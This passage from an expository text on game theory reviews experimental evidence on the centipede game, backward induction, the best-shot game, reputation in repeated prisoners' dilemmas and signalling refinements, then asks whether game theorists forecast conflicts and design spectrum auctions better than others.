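At move 4 the second player earns $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so they should take. Anticipating this, the first player should take at move 3. By the same reasoning, the second player should take at move 2 and the first player should take the 40 cents at move 1. Every other Nash equilibrium also ends at the first move, because if play went further, someone would be passing to an opponent who was certain to take, and would do better to take first. The game therefore tests both Nash equilibrium and backward induction.

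In the first experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), play rarely matched the backward-induction prediction that the first player takes at once. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player did so in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games, and 15% of games with higher stakes. Engineering & Science reports that only one of 138 participants took at every opportunity. Later games in a session tended to end sooner, as people who had lost out by passing began to take earlier.

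Levine finds the opposite puzzle in the same data, which is that people took the money too soon. In *Does Economic Theory Fail?*, another chapter of his book, he starts from the last move, where 18% of second players passed and gave up $1.60 so that their opponent could have $5.60 more. A selfish first player at move 3 can take $1.60 for certain, or pass for an 18% chance of $6.40 and otherwise $0.80, which averages $1.81. Passing is better whenever more than one second player in seven is that generous, and the same reasoning supports passing at the earlier moves. On his reading, players who took the money at move 1 were wrong but could never find that out.

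McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a similar explanation at the time. They still assumed equilibrium play but added a small chance that an opponent was an altruist who always passes. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early, because the opponent might be an altruist or might mistake the player for one. With some random errors included, the model fitted the data well.

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey then tested the added assumption on a game it had not been designed for, in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. The two pots start equal, and their total stays the same throughout. Each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one, so two pots of $1 become 75 cents and $1.25. An altruist has no reason to pass, since passing creates no money and makes the division less equal. Both selfish and generous players should therefore take at the first move, but more than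 half of the games continued past it.

This result shows that altruism cannot be the whole reason for passing, though it may still be part of the reason in the original game, where some people gave money away at the last move. The researchers turned to quantal response equilibrium, which fitted both experiments, but only after they had seen both sets of data.

### Chess players

If people pass because they cannot reason backwards, expert chess players should play closer to the equilibrium. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that they did. In the field experiment, 69% of chess players who moved first stopped the game immediately, as did every Grandmaster. In the laboratory, students who played against chess players also came close to the equilibrium.

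In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the field experiment with 206 chess players at two American tournaments. They used the same payoffs, which started at $4 and $1 and rose to $256 and $64 if neither player stopped in six moves. Only 3.9% of first movers stopped immediately, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Of the players who reached the last move, 37% passed, giving up $64 so that a stranger could have $224 more.

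The same people played a game that tests backward induction more directly. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. A player who makes the total 90 is sure to win, because whatever the opponent adds, the remainder is between 1 and 9. The same is true of 80, and so on down to 10, so the second mover can always win. Generosity and beliefs about the opponent make no difference to the best move.

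In 57% of pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes from then on. When players could add up to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity. Even among experts, backward reasoning depended heavily on how easy the pattern was to see.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at the first move. They had just shown that they could reason backwards but chose not to act on it. Given how others behaved, they were right, since first movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping. A Grandmaster who passed all the way to the end explained that the opponent "is my friend" and could be trusted.

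Nobody has convincingly explained why the two studies disagree. Levitt and colleagues had each pair play several games, but that doesn't seem to be the reason, because even fewer players stopped at once among those who played the centipede game first. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing another chess player, while Levitt and colleagues' participants probably only assumed it. The best move also depends on what the other player will do. Passing was a best response in Levitt and colleagues' study, but stopping immediately was a best response in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's if most second movers there were also ready to stop. The chess results are therefore poor evidence about reasoning ability, and the 69% is weak evidence that expertise brings people to the equilibrium.

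### Asking for a move or for a plan

An experimenter can ask people to state a strategy in advance instead of playing move by move. Standard theory predicts the same behaviour either way. Kohlberg and Mertens, who proposed strategic stability, wanted any solution concept to give the same solutions for two games that differ only in this respect.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had each participant play six centipede games under three procedures. In one, participants chose move by move. In another, they stated only where they would first stop. In the third, they stated a choice for each of their turns, including turns they would not reach because they had chosen to stop earlier.

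People stopped later when they stated only a stopping point. Compared with playing move by move, stating a complete plan made no significant difference in five of the six games. So planning ahead does not in itself change behaviour. The number of options the procedure presents seems to matter instead.

A version of the cognitive hierarchy model predicted this pattern. A level-0 player picks at random among the available options. With three turns, such a player stops at the first turn half the time when playing move by move. When asked for a stopping point, the player has four options (the first turn, the second, the third or never) and picks the first turn only a quarter of the time. A complete plan specifies whether to stop or pass at each turn, and four of the eight possible plans stop at the first, so the probability is again a half. More sophisticated players have more reason to pass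 if they expect others to stop later.

The researchers had registered the design and analysis beforehand, and the effect went in the predicted direction in all six games. The model was worse at predicting which games would show the largest effect until the researchers added quantal responses. Changing the assumed payoffs cannot explain the difference between procedures, since the same people played for the same money under each one.

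### When a selfish prediction succeeds

The best-shot game is a fairer test of subgame perfection because its Nash equilibria have different outcomes. Two players contribute to a project in turn, the second after seeing what the first has paid. Only the larger contribution counts, and both players receive the benefit it produces. Levine gives the payoffs from an experiment that Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer published in 1989.

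| Larger contribution | Benefit to each player | Net gain to someone who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

If the first player pays nothing, a selfish second player does best by paying $3.28. The first player should therefore pay nothing and collect $3.70, leaving the second with 42 cents. In another Nash equilibrium, the first player pays $3.28 because the second plans to pay nothing whatever the first does. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because the second player's plan is an empty threat.

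In 1992 Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth had participants play the game ten times, always in the same role. When players knew that both had the same payoffs, no first mover contributed anything in the last eight rounds, as subgame perfection predicts. Other participants saw only their own payoffs. Most of their games also ended with one player paying $3.28 and the other nothing, but in more than half of those the first player paid, an outcome that subgame perfection rules out.

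Levine argues that this is not a real failure, since nobody can work out what an opponent will do without knowing what the opponent wants. Experience does not correct the mistake, because a first mover who pays $3.28 sees the second pay nothing and never learns that the second would have paid if the first had not. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, like the Federal Reserve's in the inflation example. On this evidence, subgame perfection describes how people play when they know each other's payoffs, and learning alone may not lead others to it.

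The success in the full-information version is surprising, given that responders in the ultimatum game often refuse a small share. Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, suggests that people may tolerate very unequal outcomes when more equal ones would waste money. The payoffs support this, since each player would gain 42 cents if both paid $3.28, leaving the second player no better off than under the unequal outcome. In the ultimatum game, an equal split doesn't reduce the total, so a proposer who offers little has plainly chosen to keep the difference.

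Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not capture this distinction. Paying $3.28 leaves the second player $3.28 behind the first, so anyone with an α above about 0.13 would rather both got nothing. That is 70% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution. Adding a taste for efficiency can repair the formula, but Samuelson warns that the more fairness depends on context, the less useful it is in a theory.

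Results from bargaining games with more than one round are mixed. In two-stage games, a player who rejects an offer can make a counter-offer over a smaller sum. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found in 1985 that outcomes in such a game were much closer to subgame perfection than in the ultimatum game. But Jack Ochs and Roth reported in 1989 that behaviour did not respond as predicted when they changed the number of rounds and how fast the money shrank.

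### A small chance of meeting a cooperator

The hundred-round experiment at RAND raised the same difficulty as the centipede game, because backward induction rules out cooperation in every round. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered a way to reconcile cooperation with equilibrium by supposing that a player is slightly unsure what kind of opponent they face.

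Take the earlier payoffs, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Ann and Bob play three rounds. Ann cares only about her own payoff. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob is a committed reciprocator, who cooperates first and then copies her previous move. Otherwise he is as selfish as she is. We can work backwards:

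- In round 3, Ann defects, and so does a selfish Bob.
- In round 2, a selfish Bob defects, because Ann will defect in round 3 whatever he does. Ann cooperates. This costs her 1 in round 2, but a committed Bob will repay it in round 3, when she will get 3 instead of 1. A 60% chance of gaining 2 is worth 1.2.
- In round 1, a selfish Bob cooperates. Defecting would gain him 1 but reveal what he is, and Ann would then defect in round 2. By cooperating he gets 3 in that round instead of 1.

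Ann also cooperates in round 1, which earns her 5.4 in total, while her best alternative earns 5.2. So two selfish people begin by cooperating without either making a mistake.

A 60% chance is unrealistically high, but a longer game needs a much smaller one. As the end approaches, some selfish players defect and reveal themselves, so those who still cooperate are more likely to be committed. For example, if one Bob in ten is committed and selfish Bobs cooperate one time in nine, half of the Bobs who cooperate are committed. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length, so players cooperate in nearly every round of a long enough game.

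The model accounts for what Dresher and Flood saw, including the collapse near the end, but its inventors set out to explain cooperation that experimenters had already observed. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that by choosing a suitable committed type, a theorist can support almost any average payoffs above those from constant defection. The assumption therefore needs to predict something new as well as fit what was already known.

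### How cooperation unravels

Earlier experiments seemed to disagree about whether people learn to defect. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) reported that mutual defection began sooner as players gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) found that with experience the first defection came later. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five studies and added a larger experiment, in which students played up to 30 games, each with a new partner.

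Games lasted four or eight rounds. Players scored 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. With the "easy" payoffs, a lone defector scored 63 and the cooperator 22. With the "difficult" payoffs, they scored 87 and 5.

For each version of the game, the researchers calculated how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. They compared two strategies, defecting throughout and cooperating until the partner defects, and assumed that the partner uses one of them. In the easy eight-round game, two cooperators earn 8 × 51 = 408 points each. A cooperator who meets a constant defector earns 22 + 7 × 39 = 295. Defecting throughout earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336 against a cooperator and 8 × 39 = 312 against another defector. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 72 points if the partner cooperates and loses 17 if not, so it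 is the better choice when the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/89, or 19%.

| Version | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

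Subgame perfection predicts no cooperation in any version in this table. The two middle versions require the same confidence, but one has four rounds and the other has eight. If people cooperated in long games because they could not reason back through so many steps, the eight-round version should have produced clearly more first-round cooperation. Over the whole experiment, the first-round cooperation rates in the two versions did not differ significantly.

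Experience had two opposing effects. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most learned to cooperate up to some round, as long as their partner did, and defect from then on. This removed early defections and so raised cooperation at the start. But people also began planning to defect earlier. Someone who expects their partner to defect from round 7 does best to defect from round 6, so play gradually moved in the direction backward induction predicts. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played, excluding pairs who failed in round 1. Andreoni and Miller had mostly seen the first effect, and Selten and Stoecker the second.

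Cooperation may take longer to unravel than any laboratory session lasts. Embrey and colleagues simulated further play from a learning model fitted to each participant. In the simulations, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game stayed above 80% long after a real session would have ended, while in the other three versions it soon fell below 10%. Defecting at the wrong moment lost players little in the easy game, so they had only a weak reason to change. Roy Radner's theory of approximate equilibrium, in which players may accept small losses, had predicted that cooperation could survive in such cases.

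The evidence partly supports the reputation model. The model correctly implies that longer games should sustain more cooperation and that the chance of meeting a reciprocator should matter. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, also found that participants' beliefs about what their partners would do were generally accurate, as an equilibrium explanation requires. But the model does not account for learning from one game to the next. It takes the share of committed players as given and assumes that everyone already allows for it, whereas Embrey and colleagues' participants changed their beliefs considerably between games. When the researchers removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster, so committed players do not seem to be the main reason cooperation lasts.

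### Signals and the history of play

The intuitive criterion and stricter refinements apply to games in which one player's move may reveal private information, such as the choice between beer and quiche. In 1994 Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter published experiments on a series of these games, each with one equilibrium that satisfied a given refinement and another that satisfied only the next weaker one. Participants tended to play the more refined equilibrium for refinements up to a fairly strict one called divinity. Under divinity, a player who sees an unexpected signal must not think it more likely to come from a type with less to gain by sending it. For stricter refinements, the result depended on the game. Players who received signals mostly responded as equilibrium predicts, but no single rule described the players who sent them.

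People can arrive at a refined equilibrium without reasoning as the refinement assumes. In the original beer-quiche game, newcomers who think a duel equally likely after either breakfast simply order what they like, so strong players have beer and weak ones have quiche. Opponents learn to challenge quiche eaters, the weak switch to beer, and the group arrives at the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects. Now suppose the payoffs are these instead:

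| Player 1's payoff | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Weak** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If newcomers think a duel is as likely as not, strong ones expect 2.5 from quiche and 2 from beer, so they order quiche. Weak ones expect the reverse, so they order beer. Opponents learn to challenge beer drinkers and leave quiche eaters alone. Weak players then switch to quiche, which now earns them 4 instead of 2, and both types end up ordering quiche.

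The intuitive criterion rules out this equilibrium, in which everyone orders quiche, because only a strong player could gain by ordering beer. But the players have seen weak players order beer, so a strong player who ordered it would face a duel and get 0. Once everyone orders quiche, opponents see no evidence that would change their minds about who orders beer.

In experiments published in 1992 and 1993, Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt found that play in some signalling games moved towards the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects. In other games, where the payoffs led inexperienced players to separate by type in the opposite way, play moved towards the equilibrium that the criterion rejects. Players interpret an unexpected signal based on past experience, which the criterion does not take into account.

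The intuitive criterion therefore predicts play fairly well when newcomers' first guesses already point towards the equilibrium it selects, but a theory of learning would make the same prediction in those games. Subgame perfection has more independent support, but only in short games where players know each other's payoffs and the second mover has no fairer outcome to hold out for. Someone predicting play over many rounds would do better to calculate how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before risking cooperation than to use backward induction.

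## Whether theorists forecast and advise better than other people

Ariel Rubinstein has said that he never saw a game theorist give advice, based on the theory, that was more useful than a layman's. Evidence could refute this claim, but few people have collected any. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, once asked Adam Brandenburger, co-author of a popular business book on game theory, whether the theory had led to better decisions or predictions in conflicts. Brandenburger knew of no studies, as Armstrong (2002) recalls in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. Kesten Green of Victoria University of Wellington later e-mailed a similar question to 474 addresses of game theorists and received 18 replies, none with substantive evidence.

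### Predicting how real disputes end

Green had already used the same addresses to recruit game theorists for his own test, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002). He used descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a pay dispute in American football and a steel company's argument over new plants. For each conflict, forecasters had to pick from a list the decision that the parties had made. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts. A second group, mostly students, made 207 forecasts using their own judgement. A third group, also mostly students, took the roles of the parties and acted out the disputes, and the decisions they reached were recorded as 158 forecasts.

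Averaged over the six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37% of the time, the unaided judges 28% and the role-players 64%. Picking at random would have scored 27%. The theorists' lead over the unaided judges came mostly from one case, in which the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a controversial product. The theorists were right about that case 84% of the time, against 34% for the judges. When Armstrong excluded it because the board never faced its opponents, the theorists scored 28%, no better than chance. The game theorist Herbert Gintis suggested that they may have done better on the drug case because people tend to act as self-interested maximisers when dealing with an anonymous market, but often do not when dealing with each other.

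Several commentators objected that Green's choice of conflicts might have put game theorists at a disadvantage. He looked for studies in which theorists had tried to predict real conflicts, to see which types they seemed to consider suitable. These included civil unrest, disputes over a shared resource and competition between a few familiar rivals. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green kept five of the original six conflicts, leaving out the one involving the drug company, and added three: an employee's grievance over her pay grade, a telephone company takeover and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates.

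| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
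| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Green and Armstrong had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts for their predictions beforehand, and they expected quite different results. Their median guess was that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%. Specialists in conflict did no better than the theorists, according to Green's 2003 thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. About a third of their unaided forecasts were right, although experts who systematically compared each case with similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time.

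These results count against game theorists as forecasters more than against game theory itself. Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. He had five economics students rate the theorists' explanations for signs that they had applied the theory, and the average score was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten theorists who declined to take part said either that the theory did not suit such problems or that they had too little information. One wrote that he could not see how game theory "can predict the outcomes of real life situations", which is close to Rubinstein's view.

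Gary Bolton made a different objection, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of another commentary. He argued that designing a role-play already requires some game theory, because someone has to decide who the parties are and what they can do. But the game theorists and the unaided judges received the same descriptions, so this cannot explain why the role-players did so much better. The study's independence is a greater worry, because Armstrong, who praised it, had supplied much of the data on role-players and unaided judges and had promised Green that the journal would publish the paper if he answered the reviewers reasonably. Green disclosed where the data came from, and Armstrong disclosed the promise. Armstrong also called for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

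### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita appears to have a far better record. *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile, credits him with more than 2,000 predictions. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst quoted in a Hoover Institution article, said the agency tested Bueno de Mesquita's model on scores of issues before anyone knew the outcomes and found it "accurate 90 percent of the time".

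Experts supply the model's inputs by listing everyone with a stake in a decision and estimating what each wants, how much influence each has and how much each cares. The model then calculates who will put pressure on whom and who will give way. A high success rate could therefore reflect the experts' knowledge more than the game theory. In a 1995 account of the tests, Feder reported that the CIA's traditional analysts had also been right about 90% of the time, but that the model's forecasts were more precise and were exactly right about twice as often. The dates of the agency's questions are still classified, so outsiders cannot check how difficult the forecasts were at the time.

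One way to isolate the contribution of game theory is to give the same expert estimates to a formula that contains none. Suppose three governments are negotiating over a limit between 0 and 100. The first wants 0, the second 60 and the third 100. Multiplying each one's influence by how much it cares gives weights of 9, 5 and 2. The weighted average of their positions is

(9 × 0 + 5 × 60 + 2 × 100) / 16 ≈ 31.

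A strategic model is worth its extra complexity only if it regularly gets closer to the result than this average does. Political scientists have made such comparisons using European Union decisions. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) writes that his model did better than its rivals in 1994, but that alternative models did better in a larger, more demanding test in 2006, with models close to the simple average among the best performers. He adds that his newest model beats all of them on the 2006 data. But those outcomes were already known, and he says a good test uses outcomes nobody knew when the forecast was made. His strongest evidence is therefore the hundreds of forecasts that, by his account, he and others published or had accepted for publication before the events.

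In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita replies to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that experts forecast politics poorly and doubted that game theory did better. Tetlock's example was the *Financial Times* guessing game, in which readers guessed far above the equilibrium of 0. Bueno de Mesquita answers that they were really playing for a share of a prize. If everyone guessed 0, each would have only a tiny chance of winning, so a clever reader might guess a little higher to stand out. This argument redescribes the game after the result, and it fails. If everyone else guesses 0, the target is almost 0, and anyone who guesses higher loses. Guessing 0 still gives a tiny chance of the prize, so 0 remains the equilibrium.

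### The American spectrum auctions

Governments have followed game theorists' advice most visibly when selling radio frequencies to mobile-phone companies. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began using a simultaneous ascending auction, in which bidding on all the licences stays open until nobody wants to raise a bid on any of them. Binmore and Klemperer (2001), in *The Biggest Auction Ever*, trace the idea to a 1976 sketch by William Vickrey. Preston McAfee, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson later worked out the details. The first series of auctions raised $20 billion, twice the original estimate.

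The theory behind the design includes a short argument that the design gives licences to the firms that value them most. Suppose two firms each want one licence. Firm 1 wins licence A for 5 and values it at 8, a gain of 3. Firm 2 wins licence B for 3 and values it at 7, a gain of 4. Firm 1 could have bid for B instead, so B is worth at most 3 + 3 = 6 to it. Likewise, A is worth at most 5 + 4 = 9 to Firm 2. If the firms swapped licences, their total value would be at most 6 + 9 = 15, and it is already 8 + 7 = 15. Firms that dropped out valued the licences below the final prices, so giving them a licence would not raise the total either.

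In America, however, firms could buy several licences, and some were worth more together. Suppose Firm 1 values two neighbouring licences at 10 as a pair but has no use for either alone, while Firm 2 wants just one, and values either at 6. Firm 2 gives up only if both prices reach 6, but Firm 1 won't pay 12 for the pair. If Firm 2 takes one licence, nobody wants the other, so its price should be zero. Firm 2 then won't pay for the first licence, because it could have the other free, and if both are free, Firm 1 wants the pair. So no prices balance supply and demand. Milgrom showed that the favourable result extends to firms that want several licences if they regard them as substitutes, but can fail if they don't.

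The philosopher Francesco Guala concluded that theory alone could not have settled the American design. In his view, experiments at the California Institute of Technology were essential because they revealed how the rules and the software interacted. Milgrom gives theory more credit, including for rules that stop bidders from holding back until late in the auction. Both agree that no theorem covered the auction the government actually ran. Telephone companies had hired many of the theorists who argued over the design, and Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, thinks the result served those companies better than it served the public goals Congress had set.

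The Los Angeles licence auction shows that good advice can mean different things to a bidder and a government. Pacific Bell, which Milgrom and Wilson had advised, was already established there and advertised that it would not let anyone outbid it. In an open auction it could top every rival's offer, and Binmore and Klemperer report that it won the licence cheaply. This does not show that its advisers chose the format to give it this advantage.

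### The British auction and the Dutch one

Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer led the economists who advised the British government on its 2000 sale of third-generation (3G) phone licences. Their account lets readers separate theory's contribution from that of other factors.

At first, engineers thought there was room for only four licences, and Britain already had four mobile-phone companies, so the economists worried that nobody else would bid. Suppose an outsider must spend £10 million to prepare a bid and would gain £200 million by winning. If the established companies can top any offer in an open auction, the outsider's chance of winning might be 1%, worth only £2 million, so it stays away. If the last round uses sealed bids, an established company might bid too low. The outsider's chance might then be 20%, worth £40 million, so it would have reason to bid. Binmore and Klemperer therefore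 proposed that the price should rise until five bidders were left, who would then submit sealed bids for the four licences.

They tested this design in a laboratory, where the first trials seemed "hopelessly inefficient". After they doubled the payments linked to performance, the total value of the licences to the winners came within 2 or 3% of the maximum. Higher pay was a reasonable change, since real bidders had far more at stake than students, but changing the conditions until a design works is not a severe test of it. Binmore and Klemperer value the experiments partly because playing the bidders persuaded officials when equations did not.

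The government never used the design. Engineers found room for a fifth licence, and the government reserved one of the two largest for a newcomer. Since at least one outsider was sure to win, the economists switched to a version of the American auction in which each bidder could win only one licence. Lawyers and economists also worked to close loopholes, and investment bankers spent years attracting bidders. The bankers' fee, which depended on how many firms took part, was over forty times the cost of the economic consultancy. Thirteen firms bid over 150 rounds, and the winners paid £22.5 billion in total, compared with the £2–5 billion newspapers had predicted.

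Nobody knows what another design would have raised, so the high price does not show how good the advice was. The Dutch auction three months later is more informative. The Netherlands had as many licences as established companies and used an open auction, the combination the British advisers had avoided. Klemperer predicted in the press and in a paper that May that the auction would go badly, and the Dutch economist Emiel Maasland published a similar warning in June. Only one weak outsider took part, and the sale raised about $2.5 billion, against a government forecast of $8.5 billion.

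Klemperer (2002) gives the revenue from several countries' sales, here in the order they took place.

| Country | Revenue per person |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | over €600 |
| Netherlands | €170 |
| Germany | over €600 |
| Italy | €240 |
| Austria | €100 |
| Switzerland | €20 |

Investors' loss of confidence in 3G during 2000 could explain some of the later failures, but not the Dutch result, because Germany sold its licences afterwards for more than three times as much per person. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) blames poor designs for discouraging outsiders and making it easier for companies to collude.

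The Dutch forecast is the best counterexample to Rubinstein's claim. Two economists published their warnings in advance, the government made its own forecast, and the arrival of many outside bidders would have proved the economists wrong. The Dutch officials overlooked the fact that a firm would not pay to enter a contest it expects to lose, although they had every reason to see it. This counts against Rubinstein's possible reply that anyone might see it. The Dutch auction is only one case, however, and the theory was less helpful elsewhere. Binmore and Klemperer attribute the German auction's success more to luck than to good design, because the same format failed in Austria. They also have no evidence that their own sealed-bid design would have rescued the other sales. In an experiment commissioned by one bidder, that design did not necessarily attract more outsiders than an alternative,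 although outsiders could enter the experimental market fairly easily under either design.

Turkey sold two licences one after the other and set the minimum price for the second at whatever the first had fetched. A few steps of backward induction would have revealed the mistake. Suppose a licence is worth 10 to a company with no competitor and 3 to each of two competitors. A company that pays 5 for the first licence keeps a monopoly worth 10, because nobody will pay at least 5 for a second licence worth only 3. One bidder used this strategy, and the second licence went unsold. Binmore and Klemperer explained the error afterwards, so the case illustrates the kind of mistake a theorist might prevent, but it is not evidence that theorists forecast well.

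### How electricity companies bid

Electricity markets test whether firms can find equilibrium bids without a theorist's help. Green reports that Contact Energy, a generating company in New Zealand, had its executives role-play the competition in a new wholesale market. The company disbelieved the result and turned to game theory. One of its managers later said that game theory had been "no help at all" and that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened. This is one manager's recollection, and he did not say what the game theorists had predicted.

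Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller studied a Texas electricity market in which companies submitted hourly schedules of how much they would supply at each price. Most had already promised customers a certain quantity at a fixed price. A company selling more than it has promised gains from a higher market price, so it should offer electricity above its cost. A company producing less than it has promised has to buy the difference, so it gains from a lower price and should offer electricity below its cost. Hortaçsu and Puller knew each company's costs and its rivals' bids, so they could calculate its most profitable schedule.

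The largest seller bid close to that benchmark and earned about four fifths of the available profit. Many smaller companies earned less than half. They asked so much for extra output, and offered so little to buy power back, that they hardly traded. Large firms had more to gain from hiring skilled traders, so size and expertise may explain the difference. The profit the small firms missed suggests that a theorist's calculations could have helped them, but nobody tested this. The market as a whole was not in equilibrium, because equilibrium requires every firm to choose a best response and the small firms did not.

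In a British market that Ulrich Doraszelski, Gregory Lewis and Ariel Pakes followed for six years, prices came close to equilibrium as firms gained experience. From late 2005, power stations competed to sell the grid frequency response, a service in which they adjust output at short notice to keep the system stable. Prices moved around for more than three years before settling at a level consistent with equilibrium. Until then, models in which firms learn from past bids predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did. An adviser who told a power station in the first year to expect equilibrium prices would have been wrong about bids at the time, although prices eventually reached that level.

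### What a fair test of advice would need

A fair test would compare game theorists with people who have similar experience and the same information. Green's game theorists were mostly older than the students, so forecasting better than the students would not have shown that the theory helped. Armstrong suggested inviting 474 adults with similar backgrounds but no training in game theory, and letting the most interested ones make forecasts.

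The theorists would also have to write down the game, the payoffs, the solution concept and their predicted outcome before the event. Otherwise they might reach a correct prediction through good sense rather than the theory, or redescribe the game after a wrong one. The cases should include some where equilibrium and common sense predict different outcomes, because the test cannot otherwise show that the theory adds anything.

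If one group is right 30% of the time and another 40%, researchers need about 350 independent forecasts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Green's 101 forecasts from game theorists covered only eight conflicts, so they cannot rule out a modest advantage.

Testing advice is harder than testing forecasts, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Green's reply to his critics, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), suggests that if game theory forecasts poorly, its other uses may have little foundation. Binmore and Klemperer would say that their advice was valuable mostly because it prevented mistakes. Researchers could test that claim by giving draft auction rules, some with flaws like Turkey's, to theorists, lawyers and officials, and counting the flaws each group finds. They could also offer equilibrium calculations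 to a randomly chosen half of the small companies in an electricity market like Texas's, where bids are frequent and profits are easy to measure, and see whether those companies earn more than the rest.
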